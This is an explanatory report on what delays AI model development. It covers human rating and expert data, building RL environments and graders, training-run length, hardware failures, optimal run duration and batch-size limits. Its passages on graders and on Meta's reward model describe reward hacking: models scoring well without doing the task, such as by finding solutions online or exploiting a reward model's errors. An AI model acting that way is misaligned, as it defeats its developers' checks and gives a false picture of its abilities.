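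A team can collect each batch faster by having fewer people rate each item. Nie and colleagues had three people rate every pair. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen rating per pair scored 71.0 percent on pairs where all three agreed, and one trained only on unanimous ratings scored 70.9. One rating per pair was therefore enough for training, which cuts the labour by two-thirds, but testing required more because single ratings made the trained models look hardly better than untrained ones. Nie and colleagues warn that factual tasks may need more agreement than judgements of how engaging a chat is.

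Comparing outputs of nearly equal quality also wastes raters' time. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for video, explains that forcing people to choose between two videos of similar quality adds noise. In *Llama 2*, Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with raters on 81 percent of pairs where one answer was significantly better, but on only 55 percent where the difference was negligible or the rater was unsure.

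### Letting AI do the rating

A language model can compare two answers in seconds, which would remove most of the wait for human raters. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the trained model may pick up the biases of the model that judges the answers. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people check some labels with the help of software tools, and those labels then guide language models that rate much larger numbers of pairs. This method still involves waiting for people, but for fewer labels.

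*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes how to keep the reward model current between rounds without new human ratings. The method updates the reward model using comparisons between the newest model's answers and its predecessor's.

A failure at Meta shows why people still have to check the result. On users' conversations, the reward model rated the answers of version 12 of Meta's chat model above those of the previous version 70.7 percent of the time, which was unusually high. But the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9 percent. The chat model had learned to give answers that the reward model rated highly rather than answers that people liked, and on conversations from Meta's own testers, the reward model rated the older version higher. The team has since tried to keep the rate at which the reward model favors a new version below 65 percent. A developer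 who replaces raters with AI can run more rounds in the same time, but each round is another chance for the model to learn to exploit the AI judge's mistakes.

### Expert answers

For some skills, a developer wants people to write complete answers that the model can imitate. Writing an answer takes longer than rating one, but the developer may need fewer written answers than ratings. Meta stopped at 27,540 examples for *Llama 2*, after finding that a few thousand good ones improved the model more than millions from outside collections. It then compared 180 human-written answers with the model's and found that the model's were often just as good, so it moved more of its annotators' effort to ratings. As models improve, fewer people can write answers good enough for the model to imitate, and those people are harder to recruit.

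Specialist firms such as Mercor and Surge supply doctors, lawyers and finance professionals for this work. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that contracts typically last at least a quarter. A team on a three-month schedule may therefore pay for experts after it no longer needs them, although the first answers can arrive well before the contract ends.

A developer can also employ its own experts. OpenAI is building an in-house human data team, and Kourabi and Patel say xAI has advertised for "AI tutors" since it launched. Staff who already know the instructions can start the next order almost immediately, which removes much of the set-up delay.

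### Building environments and graders

In reinforcement learning on practical tasks, a model works inside an environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a folder of code. Each task comes with instructions and a grader, which is usually a program that tests the result or a language model that scores it against written criteria. People have to build the environment, instructions and grader before the model can be trained on the task.

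In January 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published interviews by Barber and Denain with 18 people from environment companies and AI developers. Four kinds of organisation build the environments: specialised startups, older data-labelling firms, the AI developers themselves, and software companies that know their own products. One founder said the labelling firms' main advantage is that they have the people and can staff a project faster than a developer could hire. Developers who buy from these firms pay to shorten a fixed delay.

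The interviews include prices but not typical build times. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, which would pay for 2 to 20 hours of expert time at an assumed $100 an hour, or less after the vendor's profit. An especially complex programming task may occasionally cost $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good replica of a complicated product like Slack about $300,000.

Once built, an environment may support hundreds of tasks, so building it adds a fixed delay, while the volume of work depends on the number of tasks. Developers can also reuse environments. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies and that such copies can be used again for later models.

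Graders are hard to get right because a model may find a way to score well without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. It may look up the solution online, or find it in a later version of the code that the builders forgot to remove. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking for this takes "many many iterations". Builders also have to set the difficulty, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent. If the model never succeeds, another expert may have to solve the task independently to prove it is possible, which adds labour. Tasks also go out of date, as ratings do, because a developer may drop one once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time.

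One founder said that experts are not especially scarce, but that managing them and checking their work is harder, particularly when contractors may be using language models to write the tasks. The invented order had the same problem, because adding experts only made the queue for its 10 reviewers longer. The interviewees may overstate the problem somewhat, since several of them sell environments and compete with cheaper rivals on quality. But a researcher at one AI lab also complained about large numbers of useless, buggy website copies.

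Programming is the big exception to slow task building, because millions of existing code changes already come with tests. Few other professions have as much finished work that a computer can check. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated system that started with 450,000 proposed changes to public code. A language model wrote installation instructions, and software then checked that at least one test failed before each change and passed after it. This left 21,336 usable tasks, fewer than 5 percent of the proposed changes. Another system, SWE-smith, gets more tasks from the same code by inserting new bugs.

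### Whether data costs more than computing

Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. It compares the combined revenue of the main labelling companies with the computing cost of six leading models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

The ratio depends heavily on what it includes. Its training costs cover only the final runs, not experiments, earlier research or the construction of data centres. A labelling company's revenue, meanwhile, may include work for customers who didn't make any of the six models. The revenue figures are also uncertain. Zhu and Kang quote about $870 million for Scale AI in 2024, while Kourabi and Patel give more than $1.4 billion.

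Zhu and Kang's two case studies assume a price of $100 per example. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 140,000 examples in reinforcement learning. These would cost $14 million, or 28 times the $500,000 that MiniMax spent on computing. For SkyRL-SQL, a small model that writes database queries, 600 examples would cost $60,000, compared with $360 for computing. They point out that data would still cost more than computing at a tenth of the assumed price. But the $14 million is what human labelling would have cost, and MiniMax may have obtained many of its examples for less.

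The comparison is very different when it includes a developer's whole computing budget. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. The figures are for different companies, but Barber and Denain conclude that computing will still cost far more than environments.

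A developer can't tell from either comparison which purchase it will have to wait for. At $100 an hour, the order for 10,000 tasks costs $4.3 million, or about $430 for each accepted task. Mechanize, an environment company, estimates that reinforcement learning uses about $2,400 of computing per task, which would come to $24 million for the order. If the GPUs are ready and the tasks take nine weeks, the tasks determine when training can start, even though they cost less than the computing. Paying double for the tasks may then be worthwhile if it shortens the wait.

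### Whether long tasks need data that takes months

Human data could become a much bigger obstacle once models attempt projects that last for months. According to this argument, a model needs records of people doing such work to learn it, including their failed attempts, test results and feedback. People publish finished products but rarely the full record of how they made them. A developer would therefore have to commission new records, and a record of a six-month project takes six months to make. Employing more people would produce more records but would not shorten the wait.

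For some kinds of work, the records already exist. Programmers routinely save the history of their code, and Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring defunct startups just for their private code. Negotiating such a purchase is much quicker than repeating the work.

With reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, so developers need tasks and reliable graders rather than recordings of experts. Writing a task may take days even if doing it takes months. But a program that checks whether code passes its tests can't easily grade the design. A model that never completes a six-month project also gets no reward to learn from, though developers can partly get around this by rewarding individual steps or starting with shorter tasks.

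AI can write some of the longer tasks too. For instance, SWE-smith combines several small bugs into a harder problem that involves many files. This method is less useful for creating tasks that resemble months-long projects, because fixing fifty unrelated bugs doesn't require remembering why the team rejected a design five months earlier.

The argument also assumes that models can't apply what they learn from short tasks to long ones. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that operates computers through their screens. In each training cycle, the latest model generated new attempts, and the developers used the better ones in the next cycle. They saw substantial transfer from general reinforcement learning to computer tasks, which is some evidence that skills carry over. But this transfer was between types of task, and it may not extend from tasks that take hours to tasks that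 take months.

The length of the tasks that AI models can complete has grown quickly since early 2025. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. So a shortage of long records did not stop a roughly sixteenfold increase in little more than a year. The shortage could still matter somewhere between 16 hours and six months of full-time work, which is about 1,000 hours, or some 60 times longer.

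The argument is strongest when the data comes from slow physical processes. Kourabi and Patel note that many biology experiments take days, and training on their results has to wait until they finish. A developer can pay to run a hundred experiments at once, but that doesn't make the cells grow faster.

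## How long one training run takes

The length of a training run is the amount of work divided by the speed at which the cluster does it:

time = training compute ÷ (number of GPUs × peak speed × utilisation × share of time running)

Training compute is the number of FLOP the run needs, and peak speed is the most FLOP per second that one chip can do. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves while it is running. The last factor is the share of calendar time in which the run makes progress.

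The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose a developer wants to do a run of that size on 100,000 GPUs, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40 percent utilisation:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

If the cluster runs only 90 percent of the time, the run takes 161 days.

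A run that long doesn't fit into a three-month project, but video models have needed far less computing. Epoch AI lists Movie Gen Video, which Meta published in October 2024, as taking 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 14 days to train. By the same formula, about 3,300 of these GPUs could do that much computing in two weeks if nothing interrupted them.

### Where the numbers come from

For a text model, engineers usually estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The rule underestimates compute for long sequences, including most video, because it leaves out the operations that compare each token with the others.

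Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count towards the computation needed for training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, compares two models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. One uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token, while the other uses about a seventh as many and performs nearly as well. At equal utilisation, the same GPUs would finish the second run in about a seventh of the time, which is a bigger saving than most teams could get by buying more chips.

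A chip's peak speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. Google's Ironwood chip peaks at 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and 4.6 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*). Switching to 8 bits could therefore halve the length of a run, provided the model still learns well and the rest of the system keeps up. Utilisation also depends on which peak it is measured against, since a speed that is 40 percent of the 16-bit peak is only 20 percent of the 8-bit peak.

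Engineers measure utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the FLOP each token needs, then dividing by the combined peak speed of the chips. The result is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another.

Better software can raise utilisation a lot. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the company Lablup, reports two such gains in the training of Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion parameters. Fixing a mismatch between number formats made training 13.7 percent faster, and removing unnecessary padding improved performance by 14.5 percent. If the two gains multiply, they have the same effect as adding 30 percent more GPUs and would shorten a 145-day run to 111 days.

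Engineers often stop a run to make such improvements. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ten days of a 1,000-GPU job, made up of 28 separate runs. Some restarts followed breakdowns and others were deliberate, and utilisation rose over the ten days. A deliberate restart soon saves more time than it takes. Making a 145-day run 1 percent faster from the start saves about a day and a half.

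### Failures and restarts

All the GPUs in a run usually work in step, so one broken GPU can stop thousands. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or one every 2.8 hours. Forty-seven were planned, for instance to upgrade firmware. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the other 419, faulty GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions, and only three required significant work by people.

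Meta still trained for more than 90 percent of the time. Even if interruptions caused all the lost time, each one stopped training for less than 17 minutes on average.

Bigger clusters break down more often because they have more parts. At Llama 3's rate of unexpected interruptions, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one about every 30 minutes, which matches an estimate Lablup quotes. Newer chips haven't obviously helped. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs in late 2025, which would be one every 24 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. Seventeen failures is a small sample, and rates vary a lot between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes a Meta figure of one failure every 7.9 hours for a job on only 1,024 GPUs, about six times Llama 3's rate per GPU.

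With one failure every 30 minutes, a 145-day run would have about 7,000 of them. How much this delays the run depends on how long each recovery takes:

share of time running = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + time lost per failure)

| Time lost per failure | Share of time running | Length of the 145-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 64% | 227 days |
| 10 minutes | 75% | 193 days |
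| 230 seconds | 89% | 163 days |
| 88 seconds | 95% | 152 days |
| 30 seconds | 98% | 147 days |

A recovery time of seventeen minutes was acceptable for Llama 3 but would waste more than a third of the training time on 100,000 GPUs. *MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting the length of training runs, gives recovery times of 141 to 307 seconds, depending on how much of the job has to restart. The 230 seconds used here is the average of those times.

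The 88-second figure comes from *Leto* (2026), a paper on faster recovery. Starting a replacement process and loading a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, takes 35 seconds. Repeating the work done since the checkpoint takes the other 53. *Leto* assumes a failure about every 14 minutes, more often than the table does, and calculates that 88-second recoveries would then take up about 10.6 percent of the time.

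Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work that must be repeated after a failure. If a team saves one every 30 minutes, a failure loses about 15 minutes of work on average. Wan and colleagues built a system that can save one after every training step and slows the run by less than 0.9 percent. The system also keeps spare machines started and tested, so a replacement is ready when a machine fails. With this system, a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs made progress 97 percent of the time.

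According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's training system continues with fewer chips after a local failure instead of waiting for a replacement, and runs at about 97 percent of its normal speed. Switching takes tens of seconds, while waiting for healthy machines would take at least 10 minutes. The chips computed for 93.4 percent of the run. About half of the remaining time went on these switches and half on rare cases in which they failed. Jouppi and colleagues report that the chips computed for 97 percent of the run for the earlier Gemini 1.0, which Google trained at a smaller scale.

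These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a chip repeating lost work is busy but isn't making progress. An estimator needs to know whether a published figure counts repeated steps as running time.

Failures without an error message often waste the most time. A job may hang, and the communication software may take 30 or 60 minutes to report it. Wan and colleagues needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose one hang manually. They also spent more than eight hours testing machines to find a GPU that produced wrong results without reporting a fault. While training Gemini 2.5, Google immediately repeated any step with suspicious results and compared the calculations of individual chips.

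A restart can fail too. Lablup's system retried automatically in 12 cases and got the job running again in only four, though this was still a better rate than people achieved. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours without. An untested cluster may therefore take much longer than 88 seconds to recover.

### Slow machines and slow data

A training run can finish late even when the cluster is running nearly all the time, because the GPUs wait for one another at every step and one slow machine holds up the rest. Lablup cites a study in which 59 percent of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had such a slowdown, with an average delay of 35 percent. In another study it cites, slow components wasted 10.4 percent of all GPU hours, mainly because the software divided the work unevenly or paused to free memory, which replacing hardware wouldn't have fixed.

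Storage problems can also delay a run. When Solar Open's training program started, its processes interfered with each other while reading data, and start-up took over eight hours. Lablup also describes a storage problem that appeared on 60 servers but not in tests on two to four. Small tests are therefore a poor guide to the speed of the full run, and a team that has never used the whole cluster may not find such problems until the run is under way.

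Video takes more storage per token than text. Five seconds of video at 5 megabits per second take up about 3 megabytes, which is around 57 bytes per token by Ethan He's token count for Cosmos. English text takes up about 4 bytes per token. The computers may also have to decompress the video during the run.

### Loss spikes

Sometimes training goes wrong even though the hardware works. The loss, which measures the model's errors, normally falls during training, but it can jump suddenly. If it stays high, the engineers may return to an earlier checkpoint and discard the training done since then.

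*K2-Horizon* records in detail how often its training runs rolled back to an earlier checkpoint. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and a program checked the loss every 30 minutes and could restart the run automatically. Pre-training of the largest model, with 375 billion parameters, had 40 rollbacks of more than 250 steps. The 7-billion-parameter model's run had 43, the longest of which discarded 22,124 of 1.1 million steps, or 2 percent. Two percent of a 145-day run is about three days. The 3.7-billion-parameter model, trained with a very similar recipe, had only one rollback, of 453 steps.

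Meta saw few spikes while training Llama 3 and never had to intervene because of them. *K2-Horizon* suggests that the spikes in its runs continued throughout training because most of the runs kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, at its maximum until the end of pre-training. An estimate of the minimum build time can leave out rollbacks, since not every run has them, but a forecast should include some.

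### The longest run worth doing

Another disadvantage of a long run is that chips and training methods improve while it is under way. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) works out when these improvements make it better to start later. It assumes a developer who has a fixed budget for chips and wants as much effective computing as possible by a fixed date. By starting later, the developer can buy better chips and use better methods, but has less time to use them.

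Let L be the length of the run in years and g the combined growth rate of hardware and methods. A run that starts L years before the deadline uses technology that is worse than the final technology by a factor of e^(−gL), so:

effective computing ∝ L × e^(−gL)

The derivative of L × e^(−gL) with respect to L is e^(−gL) × (1 − gL), which is zero when L = 1/g. In a 200-day run, for example, waiting one day shortens training by 1/200, so waiting is worthwhile only if technology improves by more than 0.5 percent in that day.

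Epoch AI has since updated the growth rates. It estimates that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year, and that better algorithms make computing 3 times as effective:

g = ln(1.35 × 3) = 1.40 per year

L = 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Much of that uncertainty comes from the estimate of algorithmic progress, which ranges from 2x to 6x per year.

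Effective computing changes slowly near the best run length. By the formula, a three-month run gets 67 percent of the maximum, a 145-day run gets 87 percent, and a 12-month run gets 94 percent. A developer who wants a model soon therefore loses little by choosing five months instead of eight or nine, and the economic limit mainly rules out runs of several years.

Developers probably don't choose run lengths this way. They weigh improving the model further against releasing it sooner, and they rarely have one fixed deadline. Hardware also improves when new chips arrive every year or two, rather than a little each day, so waiting a month often gains nothing. And the chips remain useful after the run, so buying many of them for a short run is less wasteful. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their model doesn't fit developers who rent a small share of a cloud company's chips. Those developers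 would do better to wait and then use many chips for a short time.

They answer the objection about deadlines by arguing that the limit applies even if developers don't do the calculation. Many labs start runs at different times, and those whose runs are far from the best length will fall behind labs closer to it. This is more convincing as an upper limit on run length than as a prediction of it, because a lab that wins customers by releasing early may do better than one that gets the most computing for its money.

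Growing budgets can shorten the best run, because a developer who waits has more to spend. Epoch AI leaves this effect out of its main estimate because it believes developers can, with engineering effort, add newly bought chips during a run. With the growth rates from 2022, the best run lasts 1.2 years if budgets stay fixed and 6.5 months if they grow but the developer can't add chips. Sevilla and colleagues added a case in May 2026 that allows new chips during the run, and the best run then lasts 10.2 months. Adding chips doesn't remove the effect completely because the developer is assumed to keep the training method chosen at the start, and so still has a reason to wait until more of the money can be spent with a better method.

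### How long runs actually last

Epoch AI finds that training runs for frontier language models have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. It counts a model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Only 38 such models had an estimated run length. If the trend continues, runs will reach the longest useful length in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

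Individual models in Epoch AI's data don't follow the trend closely:

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |

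Runs became much longer between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but Grok 3 took slightly less time than GPT-4 even though it used about 17 times as much compute. If the trend leads to the crossover in May 2027, a run in February 2025 would have taken about 120 days. These six models are too few to show that run lengths have stopped growing, but they are a reason to doubt the crossover date.

Some of the longest runs belong to developers with less computing power. Falcon-180B trained for 180 days and used about a ninetieth of Grok 3's training compute. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) estimates 215 days of training for a model with 40 billion parameters, not counting delays from hardware failures on a new cluster. These teams' runs were long because of the number of chips available, not because of a calculation about future hardware.

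There is little data on pre-training runs from 2026. The newest model in Epoch AI's list of run lengths is EXAONE 4.0, published in July 2025, with a run of 133 days. *K2-Horizon* reports 13.3 days for the post-training of its largest model. That figure leaves out pre-training and the gaps between stages, which would also add to the time before release.

Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Once runs stop getting longer, developers can maintain that growth only by adding chips faster.

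## What adding GPUs speeds up and what it does not

Doubling the number of GPUs halves the length of a run if utilisation stays the same, according to the run-time formula. Adding GPUs works well on small clusters, but on very large ones the batches become too big to be useful and the GPUs spend more time exchanging data. Ordering new GPUs can also take longer than the whole run.

### How GPUs share the work

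In data parallelism, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The GPUs then average the changes they calculated, so that every copy makes the same update. They need to do this only once per update. But a batch of 1,024 pieces of text can be split among at most 1,024 copies, and a large model doesn't fit on one GPU.

Pipeline parallelism instead divides the model, giving each GPU a few consecutive layers. Each GPU sends its results to the next. If the whole batch went through in one piece, only one GPU would be working at any moment. The software therefore cuts the batch into small pieces and feeds them in one after another, so that the GPUs can work on different pieces at the same time. If each GPU processes one piece per step, 8 GPUs take 63 steps to pass 56 pieces through the model. Each GPU works for 56 steps and is idle for the other 7, or 11 percent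 of the time.

Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer across GPUs. The GPUs have to combine their results after every one or two matrix multiplications, so developers use this method only between GPUs with very fast connections, usually in the same server. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, developers can also put different groups of parameters on different GPUs and send each token to the GPUs that hold the parameters it needs.

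Large runs combine these methods. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the developers of Falcon-180B used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. Combining the methods reduces communication because the amount each one requires grows with the number of ways it divides the work, while the number of GPUs is the product of all three.

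All these methods make a single update faster, but the updates still have to run one after another. The other way to shorten a run is to make fewer updates, each from a larger batch.

### How large a batch is worth using

A batch is a sample of the training data used to estimate which way to adjust the model's parameters. A small batch gives a noisy estimate. Doubling its size makes the estimate much better, so each update can be larger and the model needs fewer of them. Once the estimate is accurate, doubling the batch again hardly improves it, and the extra computing is mostly wasted.

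McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, expressed this trade-off as a formula. Let S be the number of updates a model needs to reach a given level of performance, and E the number of examples it processes on the way. Smin is the fewest updates that could be enough, with enormous batches, and Emin is the fewest examples, with tiny ones. Then:

(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1

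The critical batch size is Emin ÷ Smin. Since E is the batch size B multiplied by S, the formula can be rearranged to give each quantity separately:

S = Smin × (1 + critical size ÷ B)

E = Emin × (1 + B ÷ critical size)

At the critical batch size, a training run needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples.

In a hypothetical training run, the fewest possible updates would take 30 days, and 10,000 GPUs process a batch of exactly the critical size. The developer enlarges the batch in proportion to the number of GPUs, so each update takes the same time however many are used.

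| GPUs | Batch ÷ critical size | Days | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 330 | 330,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 90 | 450,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 60 | 600,000 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 45 | 900,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 33 | 3,300,000 |

The length of the run in days is 30 + 300,000 ÷ the number of GPUs. As with the order for video descriptions, this is a fixed delay plus volume divided by rate. The fixed delay of 30 days is the time for the fewest possible updates, and adding data-parallel GPUs can't reduce it. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 GPUs saves 240 days and uses 36 percent more GPU time, while going from 20,000 to 100,000 saves 12 days and uses almost four times as much GPU time.

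McCandlish and colleagues also proposed a quick way to predict the critical size without training the same model many times. They measured how much the best adjustment varies between individual examples, relative to the size of the average adjustment. Across eight tasks, including image recognition and the video game Dota 2, this "noise scale" predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. That is too imprecise for a developer deciding whether to order 10,000 GPUs or 50,000.

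### Measurements on language models

The noise scale turned out to be a poor guide to the critical batch size for language models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical size directly on two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They continued training from checkpoints at different points in each run, trying several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens each, and took the critical size to be the largest batch that didn't noticeably raise the loss. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude below the measured size, so a developer who relied on it would have used far fewer GPUs than the run could support.

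The direct measurements also showed that the critical batch size changes during a run. It started near zero, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. Merrill and colleagues therefore started training a 1-billion-parameter model with a small batch and doubled the batch size two times during the run. The model reached a slightly better loss than the original with 43 percent fewer updates. If extra GPUs kept the time per update constant, the run would be 43 percent shorter.

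The critical batch size depends much more on the amount of training data than on the size of the model. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models for *Power Lines* and found that the critical size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and doesn't depend on the number of parameters. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) had reached almost the same result with a different training method. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that, at a given batch size, the number of updates needed to reach a target depends on the token budget but hardly on model size.

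If the usable batch size grows with the square root of the amount of training data, a developer who trains on 100 times as much data can use batches 10 times as large. The run still needs 10 times as many updates. More data therefore lets the developer use more GPUs, but it also raises the minimum length of the run.

For current runs that minimum is probably still short. The 2024 study's formula, as Epoch AI quotes it, gives a critical batch of about 23 million tokens for a run on 10 trillion tokens. That run would need about 430,000 updates, or 10 days at 2 seconds each. The batch could be somewhat larger, because the study uses a stricter definition of the critical size, the point at which a run needs 20 percent more tokens than the fewest possible. But the formula comes from a model with 302 million parameters and may not hold for one a thousand times as large. Merrill and colleagues also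 acknowledge that it is unclear whether the square-root rule fits the levelling-off in the OLMo models.

Below the critical size, larger batches barely increase the model's loss. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a test on 10.4 billion tokens with batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. After tuning the learning rate for each batch size, the best losses differed by no more than about 0.004. Training with the largest batch could therefore have used eight times as many GPUs as training with the smallest, with almost the same result.

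Many developers now keep the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only at the end. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, January 2026) found that the original formula fails during the constant phase. The formula implies that a larger batch always needs more data to reach the same loss. In the paper's experiments this was true early in training, but later the larger batches needed less data than the smaller ones. Each target loss had a minimum batch size that could reach it and an optimal one that needed the least data, and both were larger for lower target losses.

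If this is right, larger batches late in a run save both time and data. Zhou and colleagues raised the batch size in stages from 2 million to 6 million tokens, and the model's loss stayed below that of a model trained with a fixed batch size of 4 million. But they derived their new formula from models with at most 1 billion parameters, and in those experiments they used the same learning rate for every batch size. The best learning rate usually rises with batch size, so part of the advantage of large batches may come from a rate that was too high for the small ones.

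Both the old and the new results suggest that a team short of time should consider training a smaller model on more data. Each update takes less time, and the extra data allows larger batches. A common rule, called Chinchilla after a DeepMind model, is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter to get the most from a given amount of computing. Bergsma and colleagues found that with large batches, a 266-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter needed less computing and time than a 610-million-parameter model trained on 20. The smaller model used about 21 billion tokens rather than 12 billion, so this approach is less attractive when data is slow to collect.

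### Moving data between GPUs

Dividing the work among more GPUs gives each one less to do between exchanges of data. Each GPU also has to fetch numbers from its own memory before it can calculate with them, and smaller pieces of work mean fewer operations for each number moved. Multiplying two matrices with d rows and d columns takes about 2d³ operations and moves about 3d² numbers, or about 2d/3 operations per number. Cutting the matrices into pieces with half as many rows and columns halves that ratio. If the pieces are small enough, the GPU spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

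*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates how large a training run can get before these delays become serious. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, a developer training for at most three months can keep adding GPUs without much loss of utilisation up to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Beyond that, moving data takes longer than the arithmetic, and each extra GPU contributes less. Faster chips don't necessarily raise this limit. It is lower for NVIDIA's H100 than for the older A100, because the H100's arithmetic speed improved more than its memory and network connections did.

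A second limit, at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, applies however much money the developer spends. It comes from latency, the short delay before one GPU's message reaches another. Epoch AI assumes a model with 120 layers, two matrix multiplications per layer, and a 9-microsecond delay after each. Every update goes through the layers forwards to make predictions and backwards to work out the adjustments:

2 × 2 × 120 × 9 microseconds = 4.3 milliseconds per update

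3 months ÷ 4.3 milliseconds = 1.8 billion updates

1.8 billion × 4 million tokens per batch = 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens

By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough data for a model with about 360 trillion parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion. Training it would take 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. A larger model would need more updates than fit into three months, even if the arithmetic took no time.

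The result depends a lot on the assumptions. In another 2024 report, Epoch AI put the latency limit between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. It allowed nine months of training and started from batches of 60 million tokens, both of which raise the limit. But it also counted delays inside each GPU and between servers, which brought the total delay to about 290 to 440 microseconds per layer instead of 36.

The main development since then concerns batch sizes. Larger batches ease both limits because they require fewer updates and give each GPU more work between exchanges. The estimate that utilisation would begin to fall at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP assumed that batches could grow with the cube root of the number of parameters. If they instead grow roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, as the 2024 study of critical batch size found, the fall would begin at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Bergsma and colleagues'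 2025 measurements support the faster growth, but they cover only models far smaller than the largest.

Even the lower limit, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, isn't a problem yet. When Epoch AI published its analysis, the largest known run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch expected runs to reach the lower limit in around three years. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fortieth of that limit. If training compute keeps growing by a factor of four or five each year, runs will reach it about two and a half years after Grok 4. A three-month video project is far from both limits.

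### When the same data has to last

Most measurements of batch size assume the model sees each example once. A team short of data may train on the same examples many times, and then extra GPUs can make the model worse. Min (October 2026) studied this in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, using models of 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Most experiments used a fixed set of 1 billion tokens. For each batch size, Min tuned the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and weight decay, which keeps the parameters from growing too large.

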